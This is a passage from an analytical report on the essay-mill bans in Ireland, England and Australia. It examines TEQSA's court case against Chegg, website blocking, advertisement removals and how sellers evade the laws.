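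QQI may have decided that alerts and complaints to platforms achieve more per euro than a court case, which would be a reasonable choice for a small agency. It hasn't said in its published statements whether it ever declined to bring a strong case. If it published how many reports it received, how many sellers it could identify and why it went no further, it would be easier to tell whether it lacked evidence or preferred other methods. The same information from English police forces would be equally useful.

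### The case for judging the ban by culture change

Before the English ban took effect, its supporters argued that it should not be judged by the number of convictions. Yates said the ban would be valuable because it would stop mills from advertising in England and remove the excuse that buying an essay is "not illegal". He thought that knowing they were dealing with a criminal business should remove the temptation for many students. Michael Draper, who had helped design the proposed offence, said the test should be whether the law changed the culture within universities. He also expected the advertising offence to give enforcers more influence over online platforms.

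This argument doesn't depend on a court reaching a seller in another country, because students in England and the large platforms have much more to lose from dealing with an illegal business than the business itself does, and they may change their behaviour because of the law alone. The government acted on this idea as soon as the bill passed, when the skills minister wrote to internet platforms asking them to stop carrying the mills' advertisements, as the Department for Education's *Essay mills are now illegal* (2022) announced. Because of the ban, the minister could tell them that "it is no longer a moral question", according to Times Higher Education's *Internet firms told to remove adverts as England bans essay mills*.

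In March 2020, four months after Ireland's ban came into force, Deirdre Stritch of QQI cited the removal of 13 advertisements among the law's "obvious measures of success". She also credited the law with starting a national conversation about cheating and prompting work that would let universities block mills' websites on their own networks. Her comments appeared in Times Higher Education's *UK ‘falling behind’ in essay mills fight without legislation* (2020), where Draper and others urged Britain to follow Ireland's example.

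The supporters said all this in advance, so it cannot be dismissed as an excuse for a law that had failed. But they and the government hoped for more than a change in attitudes. Yates thought a few early test cases could send a strong message, and there is no record of any. Burghart told universities in a letter that one purpose of the ban was to minimise the number of mills in operation. The Office for Students' *Trouble at mill*, written before the ban, also described a hope that legislation would reduce their number. In 2020 Draper asked why mills would behave differently without a law "that disrupts their business model". A ban could improve the culture in universities and still fail by these standards if the mills kept enough customers.

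The lack of prosecutions could also weaken the message over time. A student who was alarmed to learn that essay mills are illegal may be less alarmed after seeing the same companies advertise for three years without apparent trouble. The platforms, too, might conclude that the authorities don't take the offence seriously. Prosecution statistics can't show whether either has happened.

Evidence about students would have to come from anonymous surveys that asked, both before and after June 2022, whether they had paid for assessed work and whether they knew that selling it was a crime. A fall in purchases in England would not by itself show that the law worked, because ChatGPT soon gave students a cheaper alternative. Scotland is a useful comparison because its students got ChatGPT at the same time, but the English Act does not protect their courses. An equal fall in both countries would make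 AI a more likely cause than the law, while a larger fall in England would strengthen the supporters' case. The comparison could still understate the law's effect, because Scottish students also read news about the English ban and use the same platforms.

Researchers could test Yates's reasoning more directly by telling a random half of a group of students about the ban, then asking all of them whether they would consider using a mill. Students might act differently when facing a deadline, but if learning about the offence didn't change even their answers, it probably would have little effect on their behaviour.

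The number of advertisements a typical student sees, compared with the number before the ban, is a better measure of the ban's effect on advertising than a count of removals. Thirteen removed advertisements could be most of the Irish market or a tiny part of it, and mills can post new ones. Researchers might still be able to reconstruct some of the earlier figures from archived search results and the platforms' advertising records.

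Press reports from England and Wales show that essay mills kept advertising after the ban, but they do not estimate how much the mills advertised before it. In January 2023, The PIE News found several Twitter accounts directing international students to the same essay-writing website, with some posts in Chinese. Three years after the ban, InterCardiff found student Facebook and WhatsApp groups full of offers, including a 20% Valentine's Day discount. Private messages are also harder to count than public advertisements, so a fall in public advertising could mean that mills had lost access to students or that they had moved their advertising into group chats.

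## The Australian case against Chegg

Australia's regulator, TEQSA, is the only enforcement body in the three countries known to have won a court case under its country's ban. On 27 March 2026 the Federal Court ordered Chegg, an American homework-help company, to pay a A$500,000 penalty because people working for it had answered two assignments and an exam for Monash University students. The case was civil, so Chegg does not have a criminal conviction.

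Unlike a typical essay mill, Chegg was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, published rules against cheating, and offered a service that students could use for ordinary revision. TEQSA therefore had to show that a company with a lawful business had broken the law on particular occasions.

### How Chegg's answer service worked

Chegg sold Australian students a monthly subscription, Chegg Study Help, for A$14.29 to A$28.55. It included Expert Q&A, where subscribers could post questions in subjects such as engineering, mathematics and biology. An expert in the subject wrote a solution and uploaded it to Chegg's website. A subsidiary, Chegg India, hired the experts on Chegg's behalf, while Chegg trained and monitored them and owned the answers they wrote.

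Any Chegg subscriber could read an Expert Q&A answer, not only the student who had asked the question. An essay mill, by contrast, has to write a new text for each customer to get past plagiarism checks. Expert Q&A worked better for technical subjects, where students are expected to reach the same result, but an expert's mistakes could expose everyone who copied them.

Besides the honour code for students, Chegg had rules against its experts helping with academic dishonesty or answering exam questions. It trained them to look for words such as "exam", "test" and "quiz", and it warned subscribers who misused the service.

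Many students misused Chegg anyway. Information Age's *Australian govt sues study help website* reports that the University of New South Wales identified 335 cases of contract cheating in 2021, and that 257 of them involved students posting questions on Chegg. That is more than three-quarters, but it may exaggerate Chegg's share of all cheating, because Chegg would tell a university which subscribers had posted a question and read the answer, as it did for Monash. Essay mills have good reason to keep their customers' names secret, so more of their customers probably escape detection.

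### The two assignments and the exam

The earliest of the three tasks was a databases exam on 1 November 2021, which students had to complete that day. The same day, one student posted screenshots of the questions to Expert Q&A, an expert wrote and uploaded an answer, and the student submitted work consisting wholly or largely of that answer. The student later admitted to Monash that they had cheated "by taking advantage of online tutors through Chegg".

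The second was a programming assignment in an introductory Python course. The relevant part was due on 14 January 2022 and included two questions worth six marks each. A subscriber posted both questions two or three days before the deadline, and two experts typed answers. A student, whom the court called Student B, read the answers and used them in the work submitted on 14 January. No evidence suggested that Student B had posted the questions, so the judge, Lenehan, assumed someone else had.

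The third was a water engineering assignment, set on 29 April 2022 and due three weeks later. Monash had told students not to post it on outside websites, and had named Chegg. A student posted it within about two days, and an expert had uploaded a handwritten answer by 2 May. The student's submission contained the same errors as the expert's answer. When Monash investigated, the student said, "I relied on Chegg to complete this assignment".

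TEQSA had originally alleged five contraventions. Its *Concise Statement* (2024), which set out the claim, also described a hydrostatics assignment and a question from a quantum mechanics assignment, both from March 2021. Chegg's admissions did not include these two, and the court made no finding on them. Lenehan did not explain why the case had narrowed. TEQSA could not identify who had posted the hydrostatics assignment, but this was also true of the programming questions, so it is unlikely to be the whole reason.

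### From the exam to the judgment

Monash detected the copying and reported it to TEQSA. Chegg removed the questions and answers from its website when Monash asked, and handed over details of the subscribers involved, but it did not report itself to the regulator.

In May 2023 TEQSA wrote to universities and other providers asking whether they had concerns about Chegg, particularly Expert Q&A, according to Future Campus' *The Week That Was (11 October)*, a digest of Australian higher education news. Several did, and TEQSA said it had tried to resolve their concerns with the company before suing. Chegg, meanwhile, had sought a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether an agency has applied the law correctly. That case, whose outcome is not publicly known, was still open when TEQSA filed its own on 8 October 2024.

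Chegg initially denied helping students to cheat. A spokesperson accused TEQSA of using "selective and misleading examples" and of relying on a policy written long before the rise of AI. The company also complained that TEQSA had singled it out while viewing similar technologies less critically, and had rejected its proposals for addressing the problem. It said it looked forward to defending itself in court.

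The point about AI has little bearing on whether Chegg broke the law, because human experts wrote all five answers before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is more persuasive as a criticism of TEQSA's priorities, since by late 2024 students could get instant answers from AI products whose makers TEQSA had not sued. TEQSA did select its examples, but the New South Wales figures suggest that it had plenty to choose from.

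Chegg never presented that defence at a trial. On 20 February 2026, four days before the hearing, the two sides filed an agreed statement of facts in which Chegg admitted three contraventions. They also proposed the penalty together. Lenehan gave judgment on 27 March.

The judgment came nearly four years and five months after the databases exam. The court proceedings took less than 18 months of that. The longest gap was between the last answer in May 2022 and the filing in October 2024, while TEQSA gathered complaints and negotiated with Chegg. By the time of the judgment, Chegg had already lost more than 70% of its Australian subscribers, largely because of AI.

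### Why the court held Chegg liable

Despite the parties' agreement, Lenehan still had to be satisfied that the facts were accurate, that they amounted to contraventions and that the penalty was appropriate. No court had interpreted the ban before, and he described some of the questions as novel.

The main question was what "work" means in the Act's definition of a cheating service. The parties suggested it could mean either the effort of answering a question or the answer itself. They slightly preferred the first meaning but thought Chegg had broken the law under both.

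Lenehan decided that "work" meant the intellectual labour rather than the finished product. The Act refers to "undertaking" work and to tasks that students must "undertake", and people undertake activities, not documents. He also thought this reading fitted the law's purpose, which was to stop conduct that damages education. If "work" meant the finished product, in his view, parties could have "arid disputes" about whether the conduct had produced a particular result.

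This reading focuses on who did the thinking. If an expert solves an engineering problem and the student copies out the solution in different words, the expert has still done the work that the university was trying to assess. Courts will have to decide separately whether software can perform intellectual labour in this sense. Lenehan added that Chegg would have been liable even if this reading was wrong, because the answers themselves also made up all or a substantial part of each task.

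TEQSA then had to connect the experts' work with the students' assessments. The water engineering task had the word "assignment" on it, and the other two showed how many marks each question was worth. The students submitted the answers with few or no substantive changes. The parties agreed that the experts had done a substantial part of each task, or at least that a reasonable person in the expert's position would have thought so. TEQSA therefore did not have to prove what any expert actually realised.

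TEQSA need not identify a particular student, so Chegg could not escape liability by arguing that someone other than Student B had apparently posted the programming questions. Without this rule, a business that keeps a shared library of answers could be liable for helping the subscriber who asked a question, but not for helping classmates who later found the answer and handed it in.

Chegg was liable even though the experts who wrote the answers were not its employees. The law usually holds a person responsible for what their agent, someone who acts for them and under their control, does with their actual or apparent authority. Chegg had trained the experts, given them instructions and authorised them to answer subscribers' questions, so their conduct counted as its own. Alternatively, Chegg had arranged for the experts to provide the service, which the Act also prohibits. Lenehan accepted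 that Chegg was liable in one or both of these ways.

In a contested case, Chegg could have argued that the expert who answered the databases exam had no authority to do so, because Chegg's rules prohibited answering exam questions. TEQSA could have replied that students saw an expert answering on Chegg's own website and had no reason to doubt that Chegg had authorised it. The alternative ground would probably have been safer for TEQSA, because it depends on Chegg having organised the service and not on the limits of each expert's authority. Essay mills that use freelancers would face the same two arguments in Australia.

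The honour code and staff training did not protect Chegg from liability either. The parties agreed that Chegg's staff had not followed its policies properly, or that the policies were inadequate. The exam is the clearest example. Chegg had trained its experts to look for signs of an exam, yet one of them answered it within the day. Because TEQSA did not have to prove fault, Chegg's precautions could only affect the size of the penalty.

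### How the court set the penalty

At the time, the maximum penalty for a company was A$555,000 per contravention, or A$1,665,000 for three. The parties proposed A$500,000, which was 30% of the maximum, or about A$166,667 per contravention. They also agreed that Chegg would pay A$150,000 towards TEQSA's legal costs.

When parties propose a penalty together, an Australian court considers whether the figure is within an appropriate range, not whether it is exactly what the court would have chosen. The main consideration is whether the penalty will deter the company from breaking the law again and others from doing the same.

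Several facts counted in Chegg's favour. There was no evidence that it had broken the law deliberately or that senior managers had known about the three answers, and no court had previously found that it had contravened the Act. Lenehan described its cooperation as moderate. It had helped Monash but settled only after TEQSA had sued. He gave little weight to a shareholders' lawsuit in California, which Chegg had settled without admitting anything. The judge in that case had ruled in 2024 that the evidence could support findings that students were cheating on Expert Q&A and that Chegg knew.

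Chegg's compliance failures and the revenue it had earned from the students weighed against it. Monash had spent staff time detecting and investigating the cheating, although nobody quantified the cost. Lenehan also considered the students, who were "by no means innocent" but would suffer seriously from the plagiarism findings against them.

Since May 2022 Chegg had introduced regular honour code reminders for Australian subscribers and experts, updated its training and appointed new academic advisers. Lenehan took these steps into account but doubted they would be effective. His doubts seem reasonable, because reminders and training had already failed.

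He then used these figures to compare the penalty with the size of the business. The last figure for Australian subscribers was the most recent at the time of the judgment.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Australian revenue** | US$8.8 million | US$2.2 million |
| **Worldwide revenue** | US$728.8 million | US$330.1 million |
| **Australian subscribers** | 117,216 | 33,140 |
| **Worldwide subscribers** | 8.1 million | 2.87 million |

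The parties did not convert Chegg's Australian revenue into Australian dollars, but Information Age put it at about A$12 million in 2022 and A$3 million in 2025. On those figures, the penalty was about 4% of the 2022 revenue and 17% of the 2025 revenue. Lenehan concluded that the penalty would "sting". It was only about 0.1% of Chegg's worldwide revenue in 2025.

The Australian figures are the better guide to whether Chegg would change how it serves Australian students, since the company could improve its checks there or leave the country. But the penalty looks large partly because the business had shrunk by the time Chegg had to pay. Divided among its Australian subscribers in 2022, A$500,000 comes to A$4.27 each, less than a third of the cheapest monthly fee.

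The penalty's deterrent effect also depends on the chance of being caught. The penalty covered three answers, while a single university had linked 257 cases to Chegg in one year. Although A$166,667 is a very high price for one answer, a company that expects only a few answers to reach court could treat a penalty of this size as a cost of doing business. It would also have to consider legal fees and damage to its reputation, which are harder to estimate.

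Chegg could afford to pay the penalty. Chegg's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report filed with the American securities regulator in May, shows about US$66 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of March. The report's note on legal proceedings describes disputes with Google, JPMorgan Chase and shareholders but does not mention the Australian case, probably because the company thought the penalty was too small to concern investors.

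In its March 2026 annual report, however, Chegg (2026) listed both the Australian and English bans among the laws that directly affect its business, even though there is no record of a prosecution under the English ban. Unlike an anonymous essay mill, a public company has to tell its investors about legal risks.

### How useful the judgment is as a precedent

TEQSA can cite the decision's interpretation of the ban against other providers. Another Federal Court judge would normally follow that interpretation unless convinced it was plainly wrong, but an appeal court could disagree. The reading of "work" is also relevant to the criminal offence, although a prosecutor would have to prove the facts beyond reasonable doubt. English and Irish courts could consider the reasoning, but their laws are worded differently.

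The case's main weakness as a guide to future cases is that Chegg didn't contest it. Chegg accepted that the experts' work was a substantial part of each task, that it was responsible for the experts, and that three separate penalties were appropriate. A defendant with more to lose might contest all of these points. The size of the penalty is an even less certain guide, because it was reduced to reflect a settlement that spared TEQSA and the court a full trial.

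The facts were also unusually favourable to the regulator. The students changed little of what they copied, so the court did not have to decide how much help a student can receive before someone else has done a substantial part of the task. A worked solution to half of an assignment, or an answer that the student had heavily revised, would be harder to judge. Chegg did not dispute that the Act applied to a foreign company, so the ban's reach abroad remains largely untested.

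Much of the evidence against Chegg would not exist in a case against an ordinary essay mill. Monash had copies of the questions and answers from Chegg's website and could compare them with the students' submissions. Two students confessed, and Chegg itself supplied account details. An essay mill sends its work privately to one customer, so a university that suspects an essay may never find out who wrote it.

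TEQSA could also sue Chegg without having to find out who owned it. Chegg had a known address, Australian lawyers and audited accounts, and it had reasons to obey a court. TEQSA could perhaps obtain a judgment against an anonymous foreign seller that ignored the proceedings, but collecting the money would be harder.

Other established businesses that pay people to answer students' questions therefore have the most reason to take notice. Phill Dawson, an expert on assessment at Deakin University, said the judgment had "symbolic relevance" because it showed that action could succeed against companies claiming to offer genuine study support. He hoped it would discourage others from trying something similar. But he thought homework-help sites were no longer the main worry, according to Times Higher Education's *Chegg fined by Australian court for facilitating cheating* (2026). Generative AI had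 become a greater threat, and universities now relied less on unsupervised assignments to check what students had learned.

Times Higher Education and Information Age both asked Chegg to comment on the judgment, and neither reported a reply. Chegg's last known public position on the merits is its 2024 denial, which it later contradicted by admitting three of the five alleged contraventions.

TEQSA's statement *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*, published on the day of the judgment, called the case the first of its kind in Australia. TEQSA's chief executive, Mary Russell, promised to "act decisively" on other allegations and asked students, universities and the public for reports. By early December 2026, more than six years after the ban took effect, there was no known second case.

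Cost may be one reason. The A$500,000 penalty went to the Australian government, and TEQSA received only the A$150,000 for costs. Lenehan described that sum as a contribution, so the regulator probably spent more. Even A$150,000 is nearly a quarter of Australia's annual budget for action against cheating services. TEQSA could not afford many cases like this one on that budget, and a case against a defendant that refused to settle would cost considerably more.

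## Blocking websites and removing advertisements

Australia began funding action against cheating services before it banned them. Its 2018–19 budget gave TEQSA a one-off A$1.1 million as well as the annual A$660,000, according to *AI providers as criminal essay mills*. A lawsuit achieves little when nobody knows the seller's name and address, so in those cases TEQSA acts through companies it can find, mainly internet providers and social networks.

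TEQSA's Higher Education Integrity Unit does this work and also deals with cyber security and foreign interference. The agency plans to expand all three activities, as Future Campus' *TEQSA Unveils Plans For Expanded Remit* (2026) reported in September.

### The first injunction

Section 127A of the Australian Act lets TEQSA ask the Federal Court to order internet and phone companies to block a website that breaks the ban or makes a breach easier. TEQSA can also ask for an order to keep the site out of search results, unless the minister has exempted the search engine. The government explained in 2019 that prosecuting overseas operators might be difficult, but internet providers could block their sites from within Australia.

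TEQSA first used the power against Assignmenthelp4you.com, which appeared to operate from India. The Federal Court of Australia's *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Telstra Corporation Ltd* (2021) describes the evidence. TEQSA investigator Jillian Pritchard visited the site from her home computer over several months and took screenshots. The site offered custom essays and urgent assignments for a fee. One page was for students at La Trobe University in Melbourne and listed subjects by their course codes. The site named 70 institutions, including 54 higher education providers under the Act. This was enough to prove that it advertised to students on Australian courses.

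On 15 June 2021 a government lawyer emailed the site's contact address and asked the operator to confirm within a week that it had stopped advertising to these students. Nobody replied. TEQSA applied to the court on 5 July, naming Telstra and members of the Optus, Vocus and TPG groups, 51 companies in total.

The lawyer emailed the court papers to the operator on 9 July, and the site went offline that day. By 14 July its domain name was for sale and a very similar site was running at Assignmenthelp2u.com. The new site had the same spelling mistakes and still mentioned the old name. TEQSA added it to the application on 29 July. Within two weeks its homepage had stopped working, but other pages still worked, and Pritchard found them through Google in September.

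None of the 51 companies opposed the application. The court followed earlier cases about pirated films and decided that it could block a site that was already offline, because an operator could otherwise escape an order by taking a site down during the proceedings. On 7 October it gave the companies 15 business days to block both addresses.

Each provider could choose its own blocking method. The simplest uses the domain name system (DNS), which translates a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. When a customer tries to visit a blocked website, the provider's system gives the address of a TEQSA warning page instead.

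The order also provided for the site changing its address again. TEQSA could notify the companies and the court of a new address, with brief reasons for thinking it belonged to the same site. The companies then had seven business days to object. If nobody objected and the court did not want a hearing, the companies had another 15 business days to block the address. This avoided a second lawsuit but could still take more than four weeks, while the operator had taken at most five days to change addresses. The order was to last until October 2026, and TEQSA could seek to extend it by five years.

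### Blocking without a court order

In June 2022 TEQSA and the Communications Alliance, which represents the telecommunications industry, finalised a faster procedure. TEQSA now sends its requests directly to the internet providers. Section 313(3) of the Telecommunications Act 1997 requires the providers to give government agencies any help reasonably necessary to enforce criminal laws and laws that impose financial penalties.

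Government guidelines limit these requests to serious breaches. According to TEQSA's *Lawful disruption of access to online services policy*, the law breached must carry a maximum prison term of at least two years or a civil penalty of at least 120 penalty units. The Australian ban meets both criteria. The English ban would not qualify under similar rules because its only penalty is a criminal fine.

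Helen Gniel, who directed the integrity unit, said the 2021 injunction was a test case for "what sort of evidence would satisfy a court". TEQSA still has to show the providers that a site breaks the law, but no judge examines the evidence first.

TEQSA announced the first 40 blocks in August 2022. It said these sites received about 450,000 visits a month from Australia. TEQSA was monitoring almost 600 suspect sites, and the 40 it blocked had around two-thirds of the traffic, according to Times Higher Education's *Australia blocks access to biggest contract cheating websites* (2022). On those figures, the blocked sites averaged more than 11,000 visits a month each, and the others about 400.

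Further rounds followed, and the latest known total comes from TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity*.

| Date | Sites added in the round | Total TEQSA reported |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2022** | 40 | 40 |
| **October 2022** | 110 | 150 |
| **2023** | 100 | 250 |
| **By October 2024** | Not given | Almost 370 |
| **Late 2024** | 50 | 422 |
| **By May 2025** | 60 | 475 |

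The last two totals do not quite match, because adding 60 sites to 422 gives 482. TEQSA may have lifted some blocks or corrected its list.

The number of blocked sites is a poor guide to how much traffic they had. In *Academic Integrity*, a March 2023 presentation to other countries' quality agencies, Gniel (2023) said that the 150 or so blocked sites had accounted for around 70% of Australian traffic to cheating sites. The first 40 had accounted for about two-thirds. If the two figures are comparable, the next 110 sites added only a few percentage points. Blocking small sites may still be worthwhile if it stops them from taking over the large sites' customers, but the first round probably had most of the immediate effect.

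The faster procedure also gives website owners less protection. In 2013 Australia's securities regulator used section 313 to have the IP addresses of several fraudulent sites blocked. It had not realised that many websites can share one address, as Computerworld's *Government releases guidelines for website-blocking power* explains. The mistake affected 250,000 legitimate sites, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies get websites blocked without using s313 powers*.

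TEQSA's policy is meant to prevent a similar mistake. Before requesting a block, the agency considers whether the site also offers lawful services and normally consults the internet providers. Blocking is therefore better suited to a site that only sells assignments than to a business like Chegg.

A site owner who objects to a block must first complain to TEQSA, the agency that requested it. The warning page states that the site "has been found to facilitate a contravention" of the Act and describes TEQSA's power to seek a court order. But TEQSA itself made that finding for nearly all the blocked sites. The page would be more accurate if it stated whether a court had ruled on the site.

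TEQSA publishes a list of blocked sites and reports its requests to the communications regulator, ACMA. ACMA's *Requests to block online services under section 313(3)* states that federal agencies must report such blocks each year, although an ACMA spokesperson told iTnews that failing to report was not illegal. Some other agencies avoided this reporting by making informal requests. Two of them obtained 5,579 unreported takedowns of scams and other illegal sites in one financial year.

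### Did blocking reduce traffic?

Visits from Australia to illegal cheating services halved between September–November 2021 and the same months of 2022, according to the Australian Department of Education's *100 more cheating websites blocked*. TEQSA had blocked the first 40 sites just before the 2022 period and another 110 during it. In *More cheating websites blocked*, TEQSA cited the fall as evidence that its action was effective.

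The comparison covers the same part of the academic year, so the timing of assignments cannot explain much of the difference. It also ends on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the fall happened before students could use it to replace essay mills.

But interest in the sites was already declining before the first round of blocks. In early 2022, the acting education minister, Stuart Robert, said that searches for cheating services had dropped by almost a quarter since the integrity unit began work, according to Education Career's *TEQSA set on pro cheaters*. The return to campus after the pandemic may also have reduced demand, because fewer students were taking unsupervised exams at home.

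When the government announced the fall, it did not explain how it had counted the visits. If the count covered only sites TEQSA already knew about, it would have missed students who moved to new ones. It might also have missed students who used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a visit from Sydney appear to come from Singapore. Either error would make blocking look more effective than it was.

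The size of the fall suggests that some students found another way. The first 40 sites had about two-thirds of the traffic, so total traffic should have fallen by about two-thirds from its level before the blocks if all their visitors had given up. It was down by only half from a year earlier, and part of that decline may have come before August. The blocks probably still reduced traffic, but by less than the government's figure implies.

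A better test would compare visits to the same sites from Australia and from a country that had not blocked them, such as Canada. A much larger fall in Australia immediately after each round of blocking would be strong evidence that it worked. TEQSA already uses web traffic data to choose its targets, so it may have much of the information it needs.

AI makes the later figures harder to interpret. In an April 2024 alert to universities, TEQSA reported a "substantial reduction" in traffic to contract cheating sites. It said both its own enforcement and generative AI might be changing the market.

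### How students can get around a block

A block applies to particular web addresses on the networks of the companies that carry it out. The seller can evade it by moving the website to a new address, as Assignmenthelp4you did, or by keeping copies of it, called mirror sites, at other addresses. A mirror can already be running when TEQSA blocks the original.

TEQSA watches where visitors go to find sites that replace blocked ones. Gniel said that if a new site suddenly received all the traffic, it would go to the top of the list for blocking. This should work best against large mills, because their replacement sites need many visitors to be profitable, which makes them easy to notice. A mill that splits its customers among many small sites would be harder to follow.

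Students can also avoid a block without the seller's help. A VPN stops the internet provider from seeing which site they are visiting. Students may not even need a VPN if the provider blocks only through DNS, because the 2021 order required such a block to work only on the provider's own DNS service. A student whose browser used a different DNS service could still reach the site.

Students taking Australian courses from abroad may not encounter the block. Campus Morning Mail's *TEQSA wins against cheating website* made this point in 2021, when many international students were still studying from their home countries, where internet providers had no obligation to follow an Australian court order.

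The 2022 arrangement also does not cover search results, because section 313 applies to internet and phone companies, not search engines. TEQSA could return to court for an order against a search engine or ask it to remove results voluntarily. Otherwise, a student who finds one site blocked can try the next result.

These gaps probably matter more for existing customers than for new ones. A regular customer knows which mill they want and may receive its new address by email. Someone searching for help the night before a deadline has less reason to set up a VPN, and instead sees TEQSA's warning that they could be blackmailed or lose their place at university. Gniel thought the warning was more effective than general advice because it reaches students "right at the moment when they're trying to interact with the service". But after the blocks began, sellers increasingly approached students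 by private message, and a warning page cannot reach those students.

### Removing advertisements

Internet providers normally let customers visit any lawful site, so TEQSA needed a legal basis to make them block cheating services. Social networks and advertising regulators can act against advertisements under their own rules, even without a ban.

Britain's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), acted against the essay site Proacademichelp.co.uk in 2019, three years before the English ban. The ASA's code covers marketing throughout the United Kingdom, so it still protects students in Scotland and Northern Ireland, where the ban does not apply. Since the ban, the ASA has also advised publishers not to carry essay mills' advertisements to consumers in England and has promised "robust action", backed by trading standards officers if needed.

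In April 2022, the skills minister relied on the new law when he wrote to internet platforms. According to the Department for Education, he told them that essay mills were "now illegal entities" and that carrying their advertisements would be "facilitating an illegal activity". He also acknowledged that many mills had paid to advertise on these platforms.

The letter made the platforms' legal position sound worse than it was. The offences were not yet in force, and they do not cover platforms that only carry a mill's advertisements. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* points out that a platform may lose its usual protection from liability once it knows about a particular illegal advertisement. But the letter did not identify any advertisements. It asked the platforms to do "everything in your power" without setting a deadline or asking them to report what they removed. A list of specific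 advertisements would probably have put more pressure on them.

In late 2021, two years after Ireland's ban took effect, a reporter searched Facebook's public advertising library and found eight active advertisements for custom academic work. Three companies had placed them on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, according to The Journal's *Facebook removes illegal ads for bespoke college essays which targeted Irish students*. One promised essays that would not be flagged for plagiarism. Facebook agreed to remove the advertisements, but was still removing three of them when the article appeared.

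The advertisements broke Irish law and Facebook's policy against products that promote cheating, so Facebook could have removed them even without the ban. It could also have rejected them before accepting the companies' money. The ban gave the reporter and a member of parliament, Emer Higgins, a stronger complaint, but neither the law nor the policy stopped the advertisements from running. QQI had cited 13 removals as evidence of success the year before, and a single search found more than half that many advertisements.

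Australia has made removal requests more routine. Early on, Meta, LinkedIn and the online marketplace Gumtree removed more than 300 posts at TEQSA's request, according to TEQSA's *Continuing efforts to combat academic cheating services*. Gniel put the total at over 770 posts, profiles, pages and channels by March 2023. In October 2024, TEQSA reported disrupting 925 social media accounts since 2020. No later total is known.

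These counts are hard to compare because removing an account with thousands of followers hurts a seller more than removing one post. They also don't show how many advertisements remained or how quickly sellers opened new accounts. In September 2024, TEQSA and other agencies in the Global Academic Integrity Network published an open letter asking the platforms to stop this advertising, according to TEQSA.

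The Australian requests have more legal force than the British letter because TEQSA can remind a platform that it might itself face a civil penalty as a publisher. However, TEQSA is not known to have brought a case against a platform, and removals so far have depended on cooperation.

### Cutting off payments

PayPal decided to act against essay mills independently of the three bans. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* reports that in 2019, when England had no ban, QAA persuaded the company to plan to remove essay mills from its service.

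A payment company can help because it can close a seller's account under its own terms, without proving a crime. Losing an account may also hurt a mill more than losing a web address, because a new domain name costs little and takes minutes to register, while a new payment account usually requires identity checks. Customers may also hesitate to send a bank transfer to a stranger who could take the money and deliver nothing.

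But a mill can present itself to a payment company as a tutoring or editing business, and it can switch to another company if the first one drops it. The largest payment companies would have to act together and share information about the people behind the accounts to have a lasting effect. No public figures show how many essay mills PayPal removed or how many of those found another way to collect payments.

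## How providers avoided the bans

Essay mills were already selling across borders and describing their essays as study aids before Ireland, Australia or England banned them, so many of them had little to change. The clearest change since then is that sellers, especially in Australia, rely more on private messages and campus recruiters to find customers.

### Operating from abroad

Australia's ban expressly covers foreign sellers, so being abroad protects them only from enforcement. The English and Irish Acts don't mention conduct abroad, so a foreign seller can also argue that it never committed the offence.

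In late 2021, before the English ban, the Financial Times bought a 1,750-word history essay from each of three websites. Peter Mandler, a Cambridge history professor, marked them.

| Seller | Company's location | Price | Mandler's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peachy Essay** | Wyoming, United States | £146 | Close to a pass |
| **EduBirdie** | Main address in Bulgaria | £199 | Fail |
| **UK Essays** | United Kingdom | £244 | 62, a low upper second |

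The newspaper sent the first two sellers a link that recorded the location of anyone who opened it. In both cases, someone in Kenya opened it. Peachy Essay had promised that a British academic called Patrick would write the essay. The company denied that anyone had written the essay in Kenya and suggested that its staff might have been there on holiday.

Wyoming does not require companies to list their shareholders or officers, and the man who phoned the newspaper about Peachy Essay gave only the name Kevin. To prosecute a company like this under the English ban, investigators would have to find out who owned it and persuade a court that the Act applied to it. The writer would be no easier to pursue, because Kenya has no law against writing for essay mills.

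Cost explains this arrangement at least as well as the law does. A Kenyan engineering student told the newspaper that an essay-writing service paid him about £1.64 a page, and never more than £3.30. EduBirdie and Peachy Essay charged customers about £28 and £21 a page. Mills would have a good reason to hire writers in Kenya even if their business were legal everywhere.

### Calling the essay a model answer

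Barclay Littlewood's firm is based abroad, in Dubai, and also uses an older defence. The BBC reported in December 2025 that the firm described its essays as "model answers" and offered an AI tool for writing essays.

The label is meant to show that the seller did not intend the customer to cheat, but the seller's intent matters little under the English supply offence. The Dubai address probably protects the firm better. The AI tool could also make the firm less dependent on freelance writers, who sometimes expose a sale when a customer doesn't pay, as one did at Cardiff. Whether the bans cover essays written by software is a separate question.

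Sellers used such labels before any of the three countries had its ban. In *Are Essay Mills committing fraud?*, Draper, Ibezim and Newton (2017) examined 26 websites that 21 UK-registered companies appeared to run, using data collected in July 2016. All 26 stated that their essays were for research use only, as did five Australian and American sites that the researchers added.

The sites' other offers made little sense for a study aid. All 31 guaranteed plagiarism-free work, and 20 let customers choose the quality or grade. The researchers also found at least eight sites whose advertising seemed to contradict their terms, for example by implying that a student could submit the essay as their own.

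Two of the same researchers, Newton and Draper (2018), later mocked the practice in *Essay mill disclaimers are a joke*, presenting their own article as a "sample essay" that readers must not submit for credit. The Advertising Standards Authority had just upheld a complaint about an essay mill's advertising, and Newton and Draper argued that the ruling would not stop contract cheating. Times Higher Education reported that Draper's follow-up research found publicity and government pressure had not changed the mills' behaviour. The disclaimers were therefore not a response to the bans, although sellers had good reason to keep them under the Irish law, where intent can still matter.

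UK Essays offered a more developed version of the defence. Its chief operating officer, Daniel Dennehy, told the Financial Times that "we do not deem ourselves to be an essay mill". He had also said the company tried to find out whether customers planned to cheat and blocked those who did. But the reporter who bought the essay only had to agree to a "fair use" policy. The company replied that it had tried to phone the reporter before the purchase, and that staff would have discussed the policy if the customer had revealed a plan to cheat.

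The sale took place before the English ban, so it was not an offence under the Act. If a company made the same sale now, the customer's agreement to a standard policy would not by itself establish the diligence defence. Phone calls might help, but only if the company made them routinely and could show that it had refused orders as a result. A check that works only when customers volunteer that they intend to cheat is unlikely to satisfy a court.

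### Selling tutoring and editing beside essays

The bans leave most tutoring and editing lawful, so a mill that also sells these services can cite a lawful side of its business. In January 2023 The PIE News found a Twitter account called Essay Mills that offered essay writing and English language help for international students. Peachy Essay's YouTube channel had videos on how to write better essays and material on how to hand in bought ones.

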